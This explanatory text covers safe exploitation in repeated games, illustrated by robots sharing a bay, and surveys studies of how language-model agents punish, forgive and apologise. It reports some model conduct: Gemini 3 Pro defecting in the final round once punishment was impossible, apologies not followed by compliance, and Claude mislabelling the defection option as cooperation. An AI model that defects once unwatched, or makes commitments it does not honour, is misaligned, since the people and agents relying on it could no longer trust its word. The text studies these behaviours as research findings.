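An agent can punish a counterpart that departs from the expected pattern, or it can take advantage of the counterpart's errors. In research on games such as poker, "exploitation" means profiting from an opponent's mistakes, whether or not anybody breaks a rule. Exploitation is risky because the opponent may be pretending to be weak. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, define safe exploitation as profiting from errors while guaranteeing, on average, at least the value of the game, which is what a player can secure against a perfect opponent.

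In 2015, Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm showed how to do this in repeated games where one player's gain is the other's loss. The player's freedom to take risks depends on what it has already gained from the opponent's errors:

1. A starts with a balance of zero. Its secure strategy guarantees an average payoff of v.
2. In each round, A chooses the policy that does best against its model of B, but only from policies whose worst-case average is no lower than v minus the balance.
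3. After the round, A adds to the balance the average payoff of its policy against what B actually did, minus v.

A never risks more than it holds, so the balance can't become negative. A's average payoff over any number of rounds is therefore at least v, even if its model of B is completely wrong. A has to count its policy's average payoff rather than the round's actual result, because a lucky win doesn't show that B made an error.

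The guarantee concerns only A's own payoff, so A can use the same accounts to decide how far to trust B after B has broken the convention. Suppose A's secure option is to wait short of the bay, which loses at most 10 seconds. If B pulls in promptly, A loses only 4 seconds and adds 6 to its balance. If A instead proceeds as the convention allows, ready to brake, it loses nothing if B yields and 25 seconds if B doesn't, which is 15 worse than the secure option. After three meetings in which A waits and B pulls in promptly, A's balance is 18, which covers that extra loss, so A can trust B again. If B then drives on, the balance falls to 3 and A goes back to waiting. The account should cover only delays. A must be able to stop in time under either option, since no time saved would justify a collision.

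Other researchers fix the allowance in advance. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) requires every policy to stay within a set distance of the secure strategy's guarantee, even a policy used only to learn about the opponent. The player can therefore experiment before it has gained anything, but it can lose up to the allowance in each round.

A player without an earned balance has to trade opportunity against risk. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) calculates this trade-off for matching pennies, a game in which one player wins 1 unit if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. A player that ignores its belief about the opponent can fall up to 1 unit short of the best response, whether the belief is right or wrong. A player that relies on the belief completely matches the best response when the belief is right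 but can fall 2 units short when it is wrong. Under any strategy, the largest possible shortfalls in these two cases add up to at least 2 units. However, *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) proves that when a zero-sum game is repeated over many rounds, a player can exploit weak strategies with essentially no expected risk.

### How language-model agents respond to a violation

Some early language models were very unforgiving in repeated games. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, a model from 2023, play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a program that defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. It returned to cooperation when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, much as people had been more forgiving when errors were possible.

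GPT-4 also had trouble taking turns. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones, and people often settle on alternating. Against a program that alternated, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so the two coordinated only half the time. It could predict the pattern from the fifth round onwards but didn't act on its prediction. When the researchers prompted it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate. In an experiment with 195 people, this prompt improved coordination in the Battle of the Sexes and slightly increased joint cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

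Later models vary in how well they coordinate. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 reached nearly perfect coordination in a repeated Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4o did moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) found that language models responded within a few rounds when an opponent changed its strategy. Greater reasoning ability doesn't necessarily help, since *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) reports that models with explicit reasoning cooperated less and did less to enforce norms.

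Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models in games that mostly lasted ten rounds. These three show how widely they differed:

| Model | Cooperated after the opponent cooperated | Cooperated after the opponent defected | Cooperated in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
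| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Under 3% |

The Gemini 3 models almost never cooperated after a defection, so Affonso calls them grudge-holders. The second column can't establish this, because a tit-for-tat player would also score zero there, yet would return to cooperation as soon as its opponent did. The last column is easier to interpret, since it shows that Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating once nobody could punish it. The newest models in the study played each opponent only once per game, so their individual figures are imprecise. Cooperation also changed greatly between versions, from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. An agent therefore shouldn't assume that a counterpart will behave the same way after its operator updates the model.

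Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested whether agents return to cooperation. Two agents based on Google's Gemini Pro chose how much to produce, and high production by one reduced the other's profit. They settled on 3.75 units each, which gave them the highest joint profit. The researchers then forced one agent to produce 5.625 units, and the other retaliated by producing 5. When they made the first agent cut its production to 2.5, the other went back to 3.75.

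Yao and colleagues call the cut an apology. Against an opponent that produces 3.75, choosing 2.5 instead of 3.75 loses about 6.3 units of profit, while overproducing gains only 3.5. This was one test of one model. In another game in the same study, the prompt told agents to punish exploitation, so the retaliation may partly reflect the instructions.

An agent gives up much less when it apologises only in words. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) paired agents running the same model and told them how they had supposedly played the last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent could apologise before both chose their next action. When GPT-5.5 apologised for its own defection, it cooperated in the next round 96 percent of the time, but the agent it had defected against cooperated only 66 percent of the time. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 99 and 46 percent.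 Mistral Large 3 often apologised after the other agent had defected. In all 30 such trials in which the agents saw only the last round, both then defected.

In a second experiment, an agent could add compensation by taking over some of the other's penalty points. These are the results after an agent had defected against a cooperating partner:

| Model | Apologies with compensation | Both agents then cooperated |
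|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

Compensation was therefore a good sign with two of the models and a poor one with the others. Claude's apologies led to mutual cooperation more often without compensation, in 9 of 16 trials. The agents chose whether to pay, so the figures don't show what effect the payment had. The experiment also ended after one more action, so it can't show whether any renewed cooperation lasted.

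### Returning to the convention

B has meaningfully resumed compliance only if it follows the convention when it would have gained from a violation. If B waits while A blocks the bridge, it has no alternative, so its waiting is weak evidence of how it will act at the next meeting. A promise or an apology is also weak evidence until B acts on it. A concession in which B gives up more than it gained is stronger evidence, though the results for Claude and Mistral show that even this may not lead to renewed cooperation.

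A doesn't need to establish that B has become sincere. An exploiter that complies because it expects punishment is behaving as the convention requires, and A gains nothing by continuing to punish it. But A should keep its ability to detect the next violation.

Punishment can stop after a fixed time or once B has earned it by complying. If both parties use the second rule, they can get stuck punishing each other. Suppose each robot punishes until the other has complied for two meetings in a row. If A makes one mistake, B punishes it at the next two meetings. A sees the first of these punishments as a violation and begins its own. Each then keeps seeing violations by the other, and neither stops until further errors happen to break the cycle. A fixed period ends the cycle even if both robots believe they are in the right, provided that neither treats the other's punishment as a new offence.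 An exploiter can wait out a fixed period, so the period must be long enough to cancel the gain from the violation.

A should return to the convention between meetings, because a change during one could make both robots yield at once. A also has to let B know which pattern it is following, either by signalling at the start of the next meeting or by ending a signal that accompanied the punishment.

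A shouldn't try to restore the old convention if B has been following another rule in good faith, or if most other robots have already changed to a new one, because punishment will only prolong the conflict. Punishment may also fail because the convention gives B nothing to lose. If B always heads south and the convention always gives northbound robots priority, B has to yield at every meeting. Threatening to claim every turn then has no effect, because A already has every turn. A could still block the lane, but that delays both robots and gives B no reason to value the convention. If the rule gave B priority at some meetings, A could withdraw that priority after a violation.

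Taking turns works only if both parties know whose turn it is. If one robot misses a meeting or counts one twice, each may treat the next turn as its own, and their counts will disagree until they notice. They can avoid this by basing priority on something both can observe, such as whether the hour is odd or even.

Agents that negotiate in words should also describe the actions they are agreeing to. In one exchange that Ufeoshi and colleagues report, Claude proposed that both agents cooperate by choosing option A, but option A was defection, and both agents chose it in the next round. Two robots that agree to "go back to normal" could make the same mistake if they have different ideas of what normal was. Their agreement should say which robot enters the bay and at which meeting the rule starts to apply.
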